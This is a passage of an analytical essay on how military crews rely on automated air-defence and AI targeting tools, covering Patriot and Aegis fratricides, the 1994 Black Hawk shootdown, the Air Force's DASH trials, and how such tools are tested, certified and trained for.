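A system's default mode influences what a service teaches its crews. Hawley reports that the Army taught Patriot crews to fight an air battle much as it taught them to move and set up a battery, as a routine to master. Crews who have learned only a routine will struggle to take over from the computer, and that difficulty then becomes a reason to leave the computer in charge.

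The Navy had several qualified sailors identify each aircraft, and they could do it by hand even when Aegis was running automatically. A 1991 Navy training manual warned them that IFF equipment might be faulty and told them to send as many aircraft as possible to look at a contact that did not reply. But if time was short, the manual advised, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado acted on much the same assumption. The two services' approaches therefore differed least when crews were in a hurry, which is also when they are most likely to make mistakes.

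The Army and the Navy had similar systems in Patriot and Aegis but chose opposite defaults, which is good evidence that the technology alone does not determine how far a crew relies on it. It was probably easier for the Navy to keep people involved, though, because Aegis crews could hand over identification to the computer piece by piece, whereas Hawley considered Patriot's automatic mode nearly all-or-nothing.

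The comparison cannot show which default is safer, because the circumstances differed and there are too few accidents. The Vincennes was fighting gunboats when it shot down the airliner, while the Patriot crews were waiting for ballistic missiles. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which also carries Aegis, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea, according to Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *Lessons from the Red Sea* (2024). That makes two mistaken shootdowns for each service, but a fair comparison would also require the number of aircraft each service's crews tracked and correctly left alone.

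Airliners provide a comparison with far more data. Airbus designs its flight controls with "hard" limits, so the computer blocks commands that would damage the aircraft or cause a loss of control. Boeing uses "soft" limits, which warn pilots but let them override the limits. Both companies' aircraft have very good safety records, and Kahn and colleagues conclude that either approach can work if design, training and operations all follow it. By that standard, the Army was inconsistent with Patriot, because it counted on operators to catch the computer's errors but trained them to trust it.

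After 2003 the Army moved somewhat closer to the Navy's arrangement. Hawley writes that the Army had come to accept that "two people inside a van" could no longer run an engagement. It tried out a larger team in the battalion's command post, modelled loosely on the control room of an Aegis cruiser. Fratricides were still frequent in the operational test in which this team took part, but that is weak evidence against using a larger team, because the unit's training had fallen short.

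### Why checks get shorter

Demand for speed reduces the time analysts have to check each possible target, even if nobody orders them to check less carefully. Ten analysts on an eight-hour shift have 80 hours between them. If they receive 20 possible targets, they can spend four hours on each. If software gives them 400 and their commander expects answers that day, they can spend 12 minutes on each.

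Commanders can also see the same day how many targets a staff has approved, but a wrong approval may come to light months later or never. A staff that has to show results will therefore tend to favour quantity, as some Israeli officers said happened in Gaza. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that an armed force which deliberately cuts the time for verifying targets cannot then use lack of time to excuse not taking legally required precautions.

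In *Proportionality under Pressure*, a policy note for an international commission on military AI, Dorsey (2025) points out that people often tolerate errors in decision-support systems because they expect a human reviewer to correct them. But a force that buys the software to work faster is likely to give that reviewer less time, which would weaken the case for accepting imperfect software.

Dorsey also worries about replacing judgements with numbers. The law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage, but a staff may work with a cut-off for expected deaths, as Israel's did in Gaza. Software can compare an estimate with a cut-off in seconds, but the cut-off covers only the harm. Somebody still has to judge what the strike would achieve, and a busy staff may assume that any strike below the cut-off is proportionate.

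Past success has a similar effect on checking. If a system misidentifies one object in 1,000 and a crew sees 500 objects during a deployment, the crew has about a 60 per cent chance of never encountering an error. Most crews would therefore finish with the same clean record whether they checked every identification or none, but those that checked would have done more work. Patriot kept its good reputation from 1991 even after operational tests exposed the computer's errors.

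Short training and frequent reassignment make it harder to notice changes in how a tool is used. Patriot crews were inexperienced, and Hawley describes them as having what the researchers Klein and Pierce call "experiosclerosis", the belief that being good at the routines means being ready for combat. The Army's evaluations tested those routines, so the results reassured crews and commanders.

New arrivals learn what the unit does but often not why. If a unit dropped a check two years ago because conditions at the time made it unnecessary, the people who knew why may all have left. Their replacements would not know to bring the check back when conditions change.

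### Practical drift and the Black Hawk helicopters

Something like this happened over northern Iraq in 1994. In *Friendly Fire*, his book on the case, US Army officer Scott Snook called the process "practical drift", meaning the slow separation of practice from written procedure. The Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *The Anatomy of Drift* explains that rules are general and fixed, while the work is local and keeps changing. People cannot follow every rule and still do the job, so they adapt, and their workarounds become normal.

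To protect the Kurds after the 1991 Gulf War, the United States and its allies banned Iraqi aircraft from northern Iraq. US fighters patrolled this no-fly zone, and controllers aboard an AWACS, a large radar aircraft, tracked all the aircraft in the air. US Army Black Hawk helicopters carried officials to Kurdish towns. On 14 April 1994, two F-15 fighters shot down two Black Hawks and killed all 26 people on board.

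Nearly all the equipment worked. The table shows how practice had moved away from the plan, based on *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* by Leveson, Allen and Storey.

| The plan | What people did | Why it seemed sensible | Effect on 14 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters check the zone before other allied aircraft enter | Helicopters had an official exemption | They made frequent trips to a base just inside the zone | The F-15 pilots had not heard of the exemption and expected no friendly helicopters |
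| Aircraft change radio frequency on entering the zone | Helicopters stayed on the old frequency | They lacked the fighters' anti-jamming radios | The two groups of pilots could not hear each other |
| One AWACS controller hands aircraft over to another at the border | The first controller kept the helicopters | They usually stayed near the border and soon left | The controller responsible for the zone did not know they were there |
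| All pilots know the day's flights | Only the F-16 squadron got the helicopters' schedule | F-16s sometimes flew low enough to meet helicopters, and F-15s did not | The F-15 pilots had no schedule to check |

The commander of the whole operation could easily have missed the last of these differences. He flew F-16s, saw the helicopters' flights in the F-16 squadron's briefings and assumed that the F-15 pilots' briefings included them too.

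These arrangements worked while the helicopters stayed near the border. On 14 April they flew on to Irbil, deep inside the zone. They told the controller they were going to "Lima", a code name he did not recognise or look up. The helicopters then disappeared from the AWACS's radar among the mountains. The display kept moving their track at its last known speed and direction, but without the "H" that marked it as a helicopter. The senior controller later testified that his crew had thought it most accurate to remove the symbol, because the display also went to commanders on the ground and nobody knew where the helicopters were.

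The lead F-15 pilot found two slow aircraft on his radar and reported them. The controllers first said they had nothing there, then said they could see something, but never suggested that the aircraft might be friendly. The F-15's equipment queried the helicopters electronically and got no proper reply. The pilot flew past to look. The Black Hawks were carrying extra fuel tanks that made them resemble the Russian-built Hinds that Iraq flew, and his training photographs showed Black Hawks from the ground, without the tanks. He identified them as Hinds and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman answered "tally two", and later said he meant only that he saw two helicopters. Both pilots then fired.

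The AWACS crew were on their first day working together. They had done one simulator session instead of two, with some members missing, old maps and no mention of Black Hawks among the friendly aircraft. Two experienced people were aboard to explain local practice, but one was on a break and the other was napping. The year before, the Air Force secretary, Sheila Widnall, had written that "Pre-mission briefings are sufficient" for peacekeeping flights, according to Eflein's *A Case Study of Rules of Engagement in Joint Operations*.

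Leveson and colleagues reject part of Snook's account. Snook says that a broken computer terminal had separated the two controllers, who usually sat together, and that this kept them from sharing what they knew about the helicopters. Leveson and colleagues reply that the first controller normally kept control of the helicopters even when the two sat together. If they are right, Snook gives too much weight to the broken terminal and too little to the routine, which strengthens the case for drift.

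The pilots' behaviour is harder to explain this way. The rules required them to report an unidentified aircraft to an officer aboard the AWACS who could stop an attack, but they did not. According to GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a senior officer had repeated this rule about a week earlier, after other F-15 pilots at first ignored an order to break off a chase. Officials told GAO that the slow helicopters posed no threat to the fighters and that there was no need to hurry. One official thought rivalry with the F-16 pilots might have made the F-15 pilots rush to shoot.

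Practical drift therefore explains well why so few people knew where the helicopters were, but less well why the pilots fired after a single pass. Breaking a rule that a commander restated the week before looks more like indiscipline than slow change. A reminder may help prevent indiscipline, but it will do little about a practice that everyone considers normal.

According to testimony that Leveson and colleagues cite, helicopter crews complained six months before the accident that fighters kept locking radar on to them, and asked for radios that would let them talk to the fighters, but did not get the radios until after the accident.

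### Who answers for an accident?

The Air Force investigated 14 officers over the Black Hawk shootdown. A court-martial acquitted the senior AWACS controller, ten others received reprimands or milder letters, and three faced no action. The operation's commander also lost his post, so the consequences reached above the people at the controls. But the 14 were all aircrew, their superiors or officials of the operation, and nobody was held responsible for giving the Army and the Air Force radios that could not easily communicate with each other.

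The threat of punishment also makes it harder to find out what happened. Leveson and colleagues report that the F-15 pilots' explanations changed significantly between the day of the shootdown and the official investigation a week later, when they faced possible charges of negligent homicide. The controllers disagreed about which of them had been responsible for tracking the helicopters. If people cannot safely admit that they stopped following a procedure, designers and commanders will go on believing that everyone follows it.

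*Machine Failing* makes a similar complaint about the Vincennes. The Navy's 153-page report mentions the captain more than 70 times but never names RCA, the company that developed Aegis. Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who wrote the article, thinks the officers who staff such boards want to avoid implicating senior procurement officials. The count of names is weak evidence for this, since any inquiry into a captain's decision will mention him often, and the report did recommend changes to the displays. Ding's example of the McCain is stronger, because the Navy dismissed the ship's top officers but held nobody accountable for the software, and kept the same contractor, Northrop Grumman, to design the new controls.

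Developers can also pass a problem on to trainers before any accident happens. Hawley reviewed 20 years of Patriot assessments and found that officials often dismissed evidence of operators' difficulties as "training issues" to fix later, and usually nobody fixed them. This lets a project put its software into service on time, but leaves the training schools to deal with the fault. Hawley also blames his own profession, writing that specialists in fitting equipment to soldiers saw the warning signs in test results and failed to raise the alarm.

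### Does the trouble start with waterfall development?

Ding argues that studies of military accidents start too late, because they look at how a force used a system after fielding it, years after its developers had made most of the important choices. He blames waterfall development, in which users try the software late. He cites one study of military aviation mishaps that attributed 70 to 90 per cent of safety-related decisions to the concept stage, although that figure does not show what share of accidents resulted from those decisions.

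In his account, waterfall development leads to accidents along three pathways:

- It produces confusing controls, because developers see too little of how people will use them. Hawley told Ding that an early Patriot interface was so sensitive that "An insect could land on it even and change the settings."
- It leaves hidden weaknesses undiscovered. More contact with users might have told Patriot's developers that crews would run the system for days without a restart, as they did at Dhahran.
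- It makes known faults hard to correct, because by the time users report them the design is finished and changing it is slow and expensive. The Army had already spent its money on the insect-prone interface, so it fielded it.

Ding tests this against two older theories. Normal accident theory holds that accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that one failure quickly sets off another. In 1979, for instance, American warning computers reported a large Soviet nuclear attack after somebody loaded a training tape just as a circuit briefly failed. High reliability theory, which grew partly out of studies of US aircraft carriers, holds that organisations can run dangerous systems safely if they defer to experienced operators, learn from failures and put safety first.

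Each theory can claim something in each of Ding's three accidents.

| Accident | Complexity and coupling | Weak organisation | Waterfall development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Aegis may have reused the airliner's track number | Crew had little experience of Aegis under stress | RCA rejected an engineer's request for a better altitude display |
| Patriot, 2003 | Several radars together may have created a false missile | Army trained crews in drills and trust | Tests had shown that the system confused aircraft with missiles |
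| McCain, 2017 | Several stations could take over steering and engines | Tired crew, poorly trained on the console | Developers did not consult the Navy's own experts on usability |

All three theories fit, so Ding looks for evidence that only his own would predict, such as a fault that developers knew about, that did not make the system more complex and that training could not have fixed. Patriot's tendency to confuse aircraft with anti-radiation missiles nearly fits this description. It was neither a surprise nor a rare coincidence, so normal accident theory explains it poorly.

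Ding is less convincing when he argues that even experienced Patriot operators would have had too little time and information to overrule the computer. The British inquiry said the crew had about a minute, and a crew trained to spot false alarms might well have waited for the computer to reclassify the Tornado. The accidental launch at the F-18 depended on a workaround that commanders invented during the war, so no developer could have tested it with users beforehand.

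High reliability theory values experienced operators who bypass procedures when safety requires it. The McCain collision is a problem for this theory because the ship's commander bypassed the normal steering modes and made an accident more likely. Ding adds that crews told the Navy they regularly switched off the touch screen to avoid moving the rudder by accident. They were right about the danger, but the developers seem not to have heard about it until after the collision, when a Navy survey found that crews "overwhelmingly" preferred mechanical controls.

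The biggest weakness in Ding's test is the choice of cases. All three accidents involved software built with the waterfall method, but most US military software was built that way. If the share was 95 per cent, three randomly chosen accidents would all involve waterfall software about 86 per cent of the time, even if the method had no effect on safety. Showing that the method raises the risk would require comparing accident rates for many systems built in different ways.

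His fourth case goes a small way towards this. During the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, the US Air Force scheduled flights with software from Kessel Run, an in-house team that developed its tools in short cycles with users. The software began to fail as the operation grew to 2,627 flights, more than it could handle. The team worked with users to fix it within 12 hours. Ding acknowledges that this was a single mission and that a scheduling error would have done less harm than a mistaken missile launch. The case shows that the team could repair its software quickly, but it is weak evidence on whether the team would have prevented an accident like that of the Vincennes.

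All four cases are American, because Ding had access to American archives and interviewees. Other countries buy software under different rules, and some have much closer ties between soldiers and developers, so the argument may not apply to them.

Even so, Ding probably identifies something the other theories miss. They can explain why a crew failed to cope with a bad display, but not why the display stayed bad for years after someone complained about it. He argues that waterfall development persists because established contractors might lose work to more flexible competitors if it were replaced, and because procurement officials built their careers on it. These are also organisational pressures, but they act on offices that operators never see.

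### Does faster targeting weaken restraint?

Shereshevsky and Shany also worry that decision-support systems could greatly increase destruction even if every strike were lawful and every target correctly identified.

Shereshevsky's argument starts from the fact that the law of war permits attacks on enemy forces but never requires them. Armed forces have held back because they could not find every lawful target, but also for moral reasons or because a strike would not have been useful. Faster software removes only the first of these limits, and Shereshevsky thinks this is most dangerous when the two sides hate each other so much that the moral and political restraints are already weak.

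The argument remains theoretical, and one can reply that commanders set the level of force through their rules, whatever tools their staffs have. For example, Israel's leaders loosened their limits on civilian casualties on the first day of the Gaza war, and the US carried out fewer strikes in Somalia under President Biden while the Pentagon expanded Maven.

Suppose the law would allow 5,000 strikes in a campaign, commanders are willing to order 1,000, and their staff can find only 200 targets. There will be 200 strikes. If software lets the staff find 3,000 targets, there will be 1,000 strikes, without any change in the rules. If commanders had been willing to order only 100 strikes, the software would have made no difference. Shereshevsky and Shany are therefore right when commanders want more strikes than their staff could already prepare; otherwise, the reply is right.

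The example assumes that the software does not change what commanders want, which may be wrong. An officer has little reason to decide whether to bomb the homes of junior fighters if nobody can find them. A source quoted in Tech Policy Press' *When Algorithms Decide Who Is a Target* said that Gospel made it possible to locate and attack such homes. That does not show that the tool caused the policy, but the policy would have been of little use without such a tool. Shereshevsky leaves open whether states in such wars would cause much less destruction without the software, or would strike as widely as their staffs could manage.

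One remedy that he and Shany consider is to presume that a strike prepared with such software is illegal if the expected civilian deaths exceed a fixed number. Another is to allow these strikes only against high-value targets. He admits that high-value targets would be hard to define, and that stricter rules might encourage defenders to hide among civilians.

A fixed cut-off is also open to Dorsey's objection that figures tend to replace judgement. It is easier to reconcile with that objection if it can only forbid strikes, because an officer must still justify each attack below it. If the cut-off works as permission, any strike below it goes ahead. A staff with hundreds of targets to get through before the end of the day can easily start treating a limit as permission.

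## How can testing show how a tool will really be used?

A tool can pass its tests and still go wrong in service if nobody has tried it with a busy crew whose commander wants answers. Testers can examine the software by itself, one person using it, or a whole unit working at a realistic pace, and each test reveals different problems.

A software test, which compares a program's output with known correct answers, is the best way to find conditions in which the program does badly. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, Maven's image recognition was trained on data from the Middle East and Afghanistan and was of little use for tracking refugees in Ukraine when Russia invaded. A trial on images of Ukraine would have shown this beforehand, without any operators. Engineers could also have found the clock error behind the Dhahran failure by leaving a Patriot computer on for a few days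 and then feeding it a simulated Scud.

Over-reliance and rejection appear only when a person uses the tool. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* mentions a trial of AI assistants in fighter cockpits in which a pilot switched the assistant off before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him. Measuring the software's accuracy would not have predicted this. A test with one operator could also have shown how hard it was to tell from an Aegis console whether an aircraft was climbing.

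Other problems come from how people divide the work. According to the National Academies report, a team's performance is not the sum of its members' individual performances. Only a trial that included both a Patriot battalion's control centre and its batteries was likely to reveal the danger in the 2003 order to ready the launchers.

| What testers try | Problems it can reveal | Problems it will probably miss |
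|---|---|---|
| The software alone | Errors in new terrain, in bad weather or after long running times | Anything that depends on how people respond |
| One person with the software | Over-reliance, rejection, confusing displays | Muddled handovers, checks that shrink under a quota |
| A whole unit under load | Workarounds, dropped checks, confusion about modes and orders | New uses that people invent later |

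Testers can put a unit under load by raising the number of targets per hour until the staff start to shorten their checks. Staff who examine every target properly at 10 an hour may not do so at 50, and commanders need to know roughly where that changes. New uses are the hardest departure from the tool's design to foresee, so somebody has to keep monitoring how the tool is used after it enters service.

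### How Aegis crews knew what was coming

GAO's *Weapons Testing* (1988) examined the operational tests of six American weapon systems, including Aegis. The auditors finished their fieldwork in March 1988, before the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, and published the report three weeks after the shootdown. *Machine Failing* points out that hindsight is therefore unlikely to have shaped their conclusions.

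The Navy tested Aegis at sea by sending unmanned drones towards the ship. GAO found that the crew had several ways to work out what was coming:

- Before tests that involved jamming, aircraft dropped chaff (material that confuses radar) and then left the area for safety, which gave away the time and direction.
- Crews received intelligence notices before the tests.
- A partly blacked-out schedule gave the time of each test to within six to eight hours. It also listed the aircraft that would launch the drone, from which the crew could deduce the type of drone.
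- Safety rules and the shape of the test range meant that drones could come from only one predictable sector.

Navy testers admitted that it took no "mental magician" to know the direction, but they said the warnings were irrelevant because Aegis could run fully automatically.

That is a reasonable answer if the question is whether the ship can hit an incoming missile in automatic mode. It does not help with the decision that went wrong on the Vincennes, where people had to identify an unknown aircraft. A crew that knows a drone is coming, and from where, has no reason to ask whether it might be an airliner. A surprise test with civilian traffic nearby would have tested the displays and the crew's spoken reports harder, though it might not have produced the same mistake.

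The Navy also argued that it could not set up the instruments needed to record results in the open sea. GAO replied that a system for controlling drones far from shore already existed and that using live warheads would make it easier to tell whether a missile had succeeded.

Other programmes had testing problems too. In five of the six, the testers did not put personnel under realistic stress. Four used "golden crews", operators more skilled or experienced than typical users, although the Aegis crews were typical. Chelimsky (1988), the GAO director responsible for the study, added in *Weapons Testing*, testimony to Congress, that in some tests the weapon succeeded but the mission it was built for failed. The testers had not allowed for the limits of the other equipment it depended on.

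GAO concluded that the results tended to make weapons look better than they would be in combat. Six systems are too few to represent all American testing, and GAO did not claim otherwise. But before Aegis and Patriot entered service, GAO had also warned that the military would deploy both without fully demonstrating them in representative combat conditions, because it lacked suitable targets and simulators of enemy equipment.

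### What the Patriot upgrade test missed

The Army's test of upgraded Patriot software after the 2003 shootdowns revealed more, because it involved a whole unit and the unit made familiar mistakes. The system lost track of aircraft or matched radar tracks wrongly, network links failed, and the unit again fired on simulated friendly aircraft.

Hawley reports frequent "re-scripting", in which planners narrow or script events to work round a crew's poor training. Scripting usually makes a crew's job easier, so the unit would probably have made errors more often than it did if conditions had been less predictable.

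Hawley uses GAO's term "hollow test" for a trial that meets a testing requirement but reveals little about the system. The Patriot test was not entirely hollow, since it showed that the fratricide problem remained after the upgrade. But because the crews were badly prepared, nobody could tell how much of the problem came from the software and how much from the training. Testers could have separated the two more easily if they had measured the crews' skill beforehand.

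Hawley also criticises testers for treating the operators' effect on the system as a secondary matter that questionnaires could cover. Operators who are new to a system "don't know what they don't know", so they may sincerely report that it works well. A better test records what operators do when the system is wrong.

Even a clear test result may lead to little change. The Army's evaluators could require the office in charge of Patriot to produce a plan for fixing equipment, but they had no authority to demand one from the commands responsible for training. According to Hawley, the request to release the new software mostly left out the human problems found in the test.

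### Why a high acceptance rate proves little

How often operators accept a tool's advice can be a misleading measure of their trust in it. Suppose, as an invented example, that a tool makes 200 recommendations, of which 180 are right and 20 are wrong. Crew A accepts 171 of the right ones and 16 of the wrong ones, while Crew B accepts all 180 right ones and seven wrong ones. Both crews accept 187 recommendations, so their acceptance rates are the same, even though Crew B did better at telling right advice from wrong.

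| Invented example | Crew A | Crew B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 171 of 180 (95%) | 180 of 180 (100%) |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 16 of 20 (80%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |
| All recommendations accepted | 187 of 200 (93.5%) | 187 of 200 (93.5%) |
| Errors caught | 4 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Right final decisions | 175 of 200 (87.5%) | 193 of 200 (96.5%) |

Both crews accept 93.5 per cent of the advice, but Crew A spots only four of the tool's 20 errors. If each case is a yes-or-no decision, so that rejecting wrong advice gives the right answer, Crew A also does worse than the tool would have done alone. It is right 175 times, compared with 180 for the tool, because it rejects nine correct recommendations and only four wrong ones.

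Testers should therefore report separately how often users accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice. The two kinds of mistake may also have very different consequences. Rejecting a good recommendation might delay a strike by an hour, whereas accepting a bad one might mean destroying the wrong building.

These figures don't show whether the tool caused Crew A's mistakes. To find out, testers need a similar group, preferably chosen at random, to work through the same 200 cases without the tool. Suppose this group gets 160 cases right, including 14 of the 20 that the tool got wrong. Crew A got only four of those 20 right, so the tool's advice probably led it into about ten mistakes it would otherwise have avoided. But the tool also raised the number of right decisions from 160 to 175, so it may still be worth having. If the unaided group had also got only four of the 20 right,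 the better explanation would be that those cases were hard for everyone.

Testers also have to plant errors, because a good tool makes too few to show how often a crew catches them. A tool that is right 99 per cent of the time will make about two errors in 200 recommendations, and a crew that catches one might be careful or lucky. Even with 20 errors, the estimate is rough. If a crew catches four, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 42 per cent.

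Planting many errors creates a different problem, as it did in the West Point experiment, because people grow more suspicious of a tool that is often wrong. One solution is to test more people and show each one fewer errors. If 40 operators each see 100 recommendations with one planted error, each operator uses a tool that is right 99% of the time, and the testers still have 40 errors to study.

The planted errors should resemble the tool's real ones, because an absurd recommendation is too easy to catch. Some should be missed alerts, like the one that seems to have contributed to the strike at Minab.

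### What the Air Force's DASH trials measured

The best-publicised recent US trials are the Air Force's DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) experiments. The Air Force held three in Las Vegas in 2025. Software developers watched crews at work, built tools for one part of the job, and compared the results.

Edwards (2025) reports in *Air Force Completes 1st Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming Experiment* that the first sprint concerned a function called "perceived actionable entity", which seems to mean spotting things that a crew may need to act on. Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, reports an Air Force colonel's claim that the sprint showed large time savings and better decisions.

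In the next trial, DASH 2, seven teams built tools to match weapons to targets, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*. DASH 3 then required whole courses of action, such as a plan for moving aircraft from a damaged base. Henley's official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that American, Canadian and British operators took part in DASH 3.

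| | DASH 2, summer 2025 | DASH 3, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose a weapon for a target | Plan a course of action |
| Time for people alone | About 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Time for the software | About 8 seconds | Under a minute |
| Quality of the software's plans | On a par with people | 97% viable for the best tool |
| Quality of people's plans | On a par with the software | 48% viable |

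The software produced plans much faster, but someone still has to check a plan before using it, and the comparison should include that time. If checking takes five minutes, the time saved in DASH 2 falls from nearly 16 minutes to about 11.

A tool can also produce more plans than an officer has time to review. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 plans for about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. An officer who spent 30 seconds on each plan would need two and a half hours to review those for a single problem. In practice the officer would look at the first few, so the software's ranking would strongly affect which plans were considered.

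The gap between 97 and 48 per cent in DASH 3 is impressive, but it is between the best of several tools and people's usual performance. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports caveats from Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work. The organisers deliberately gave people problems outside their normal training, with about 20 pages to read beforehand and an hour to solve them. They also used unclassified substitutes for the data participants knew from their jobs. The company behind the best tool had reorganised all the spreadsheets and rewritten the guidance so that its software could read them.

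GAO complained in 1988 that testers chose operators who were too good. In DASH 3 the organisers made the task unusually hard for the operators. This was a sensible way to find out where software might help, but it also lowered the human score that the software had to beat. The same staff might do much better with familiar problems and data, and the software might do worse if nobody had cleaned up its input data.

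Officials also disagreed somewhat about the software's mistakes. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force told The War Zone that some of the plans in DASH 2 were not viable. The headline called these "hallucinations", a word for things an AI model makes up, but in the general's example the software might recommend an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. The weapon is real but may not work in that weather, so checking the plan against a list of real weapons would not catch the mistake.

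Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations in DASH 3. But the simulation could not fully include weather, so people added its effects by hand, for example by declaring an airfield closed. A tool could therefore have scored 97 per cent and still been prone to the cloud mistake.

The published figures do not include how many bad plans the operators caught. DASH 2 compared people working alone with people using the software, which is the right design, but the 97 per cent figure from DASH 3 describes the software's plans, not the decisions people made with them. One lieutenant said that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and that this increased her trust. Whether that trust was justified depends on how often she and her colleagues noticed what was wrong with those outputs.

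The trials also tested only a small part of the job. Ohlund said that producing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan a force can carry out, and that none of the tools was ready for operational use. Each sprint was too short to show the effects of months of routine use.

The Air Force continued the work in 2026. Host (2026) reported quicker decisions in a related experiment in July (*USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*). In September, Edwards (2026) covered another DASH trial (*DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*), which lasted two weeks and included the Space Force, according to Henley (*DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*).

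### Who checks the tests?

Congress created the Pentagon's independent test office in 1983 because it feared that the services were not testing weapons realistically. Before a major programme moves to full production, the office must tell Congress whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon works. This timing suits a missile better than software, which may change every few weeks and have no clear start to full production.

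The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons also requires realistic testing, but a tool like Gospel would fall outside it because it only recommends targets.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the test office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. That would make it about as large as it was in 1988, when GAO counted more than 40 staff. In 1987 GAO had found that the office watched few tests in person and relied mainly on the services' own reports. Officials blamed this partly on a lack of staff.

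The services carry out most tests themselves, so they can still test AI after the cut, but fewer people are left to question the results. In all six programmes that GAO studied, the services drew conclusions that went beyond their evidence. The independent office did not reliably correct this, since its own reports to Congress were also too favourable. More staff would therefore not guarantee honest reporting, but a small office will struggle even to attend the tests.

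The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy put more weight on speed. It called for adopting AI at "wartime speed", as quoted by Americans for Responsible Innovation. The strategy also listed testing and certification among the obstacles to rapid fielding.

### Should the Pentagon certify AI before buying it?

In April 2026 the same advocacy group proposed nearly the opposite. It wants Congress to require AI systems to meet standards that include robustness, explainability and human oversight before the Pentagon awards a contract. Each supplier would have to deliver a "model card" describing the system's training data, the conditions in which testers had validated it, its known failures and the uses it was unsuited to.

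The paper does not estimate the cost or delay, and both could be considerable. Suppliers would have to pay to test a product that the Pentagon might never buy, which would be easier for a large contractor than for a small company. Realistic data are often classified, and getting approval to run new software on classified networks can take months, which is why DASH used substitutes. Models also change quickly, so if certification took six months and a supplier released a new model every three, each model would be outdated before it was certified.

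Certification before a contract also comes too early to show how a unit will use the tool. The Pentagon could learn from it that an image recogniser performs badly over snow, but could not have used it to predict that Patriot commanders would put their launchers on standby.

The model card is still worth having because it would record the tool's designed function in one place and should cost little compared with the testing behind it. The Pentagon could then test people with the software before fielding it, and again whenever the model changed. Comparing 40 operators who have the tool with 40 who don't, for one day each, would take 80 person-days, which is modest for a tool that helps choose targets. Trials of whole units cost far more, so it makes sense to reserve them for tools whose mistakes could kill people and for major changes in how a unit works.

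The group's other main proposal, which would be easier to test, is that a person should have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks, with exceptions for urgent defence. The five-second minimum is based partly on a laboratory study of how quickly drivers understand what is happening around them, and air-defence crews may need more or less time. Testers could give different crews two, five, 20 or 60 seconds and compare how many planted errors they caught. Extra time may help little if operators have almost nothing to check the computer against, as with the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado.

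## Which training and development practices narrow the gap?

When a test shows that crews misuse a tool, an armed force can retrain the crews or change the tool. The US Army did some of both with Patriot after 2003. The Patriot training is unusually well documented because Hawley and colleagues at the Army Research Laboratory spent years studying it.

### Drills and hard cases

A drill teaches a crew to carry out known steps quickly and in the right order. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, call the result routine expertise. They contrast it with adaptive expertise, the ability to notice that a situation does not fit the routine and work out what to do instead. They would keep drills, because adaptive expertise builds on routine expertise, but they criticize Patriot training for largely stopping at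 drills.

A drill might show a crew the symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading for their radar and time how long they take to fire. A harder exercise would show the same symbol while friendly aircraft are returning along that route and several transponders have failed. The track would sometimes be a missile and sometimes an aircraft. Afterwards the instructor would ask the crew what they had checked before deciding.

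Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, warn against simply adding the errors of 2003 to the training scenarios, because future battlefields will produce different ones. A crew that has practised only the known errors has in effect learned a few more drills. Practice also has to include plenty of cases in which the crew should fire, so that crews do not learn to distrust the computer altogether, since it is right most of the time.

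A realistic exercise can still be poor training. Hawley and colleagues list "free play" as a common fault, in which trainees fight a simulated battle without deliberately practising the parts they find difficult. They also criticise courses that give little feedback or that move all trainees on at a fixed pace, whether or not they have reached the standard.

The US Navy came to similar conclusions in more than ten years of research after the Vincennes shootdown. According to Hawley and Mares, it found that good decisions depended above all on understanding the situation, and that poorly skilled operators could not do this however good their equipment. It also concluded that ships had to train crews as teams. The agreement between Army and Navy researchers gives some support to harder practice, but it does not show how much such practice improves a crew's decisions.

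### What the Army changed and what it left alone

Hawley wrote in 2017 that the most important change since the 2003 shootdowns was the Army's acceptance that Patriot is not always right. The Army added oversight of firing decisions and put similar incidents into its training. Instructors also taught operators how to query the computer's identification of a track.

But the Army did not make the training much longer. It mostly added material to old courses and did not adopt the new approaches that researchers had recommended. It also kept moving operators to other jobs before they became proficient. In tests of later software, crews still made errors like those of 2003, particularly when events did not unfold as expected. One would expect such errors from crews who had learned about particular mistakes but had little practice at recognising new ones.

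Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings (2017), in *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer*, describe the training about a decade after the shootdowns. A lieutenant usually made the firing decision, but new lieutenants had the least preparation. Enlisted operators took a 20-week course on Patriot, and warrant officers, who already had years of experience, took a 35-week one. The lieutenants' course lasted less than 19 weeks and spent only a fraction of that time on Patriot. In units, most of the teaching was done by people who also had another job, often with little preparation for teaching. One battery gave the role to a junior soldier, partly because he had a "knack for teaching".

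Crews received their best training before deploying overseas. A team from outside the unit ran three or four simulated air battles a day, each lasting 20 to 45 minutes, and reviewed every battle with the crews. The simulator's operators could introduce unexpected events on the spot, much as the Defense Science Board had recommended.

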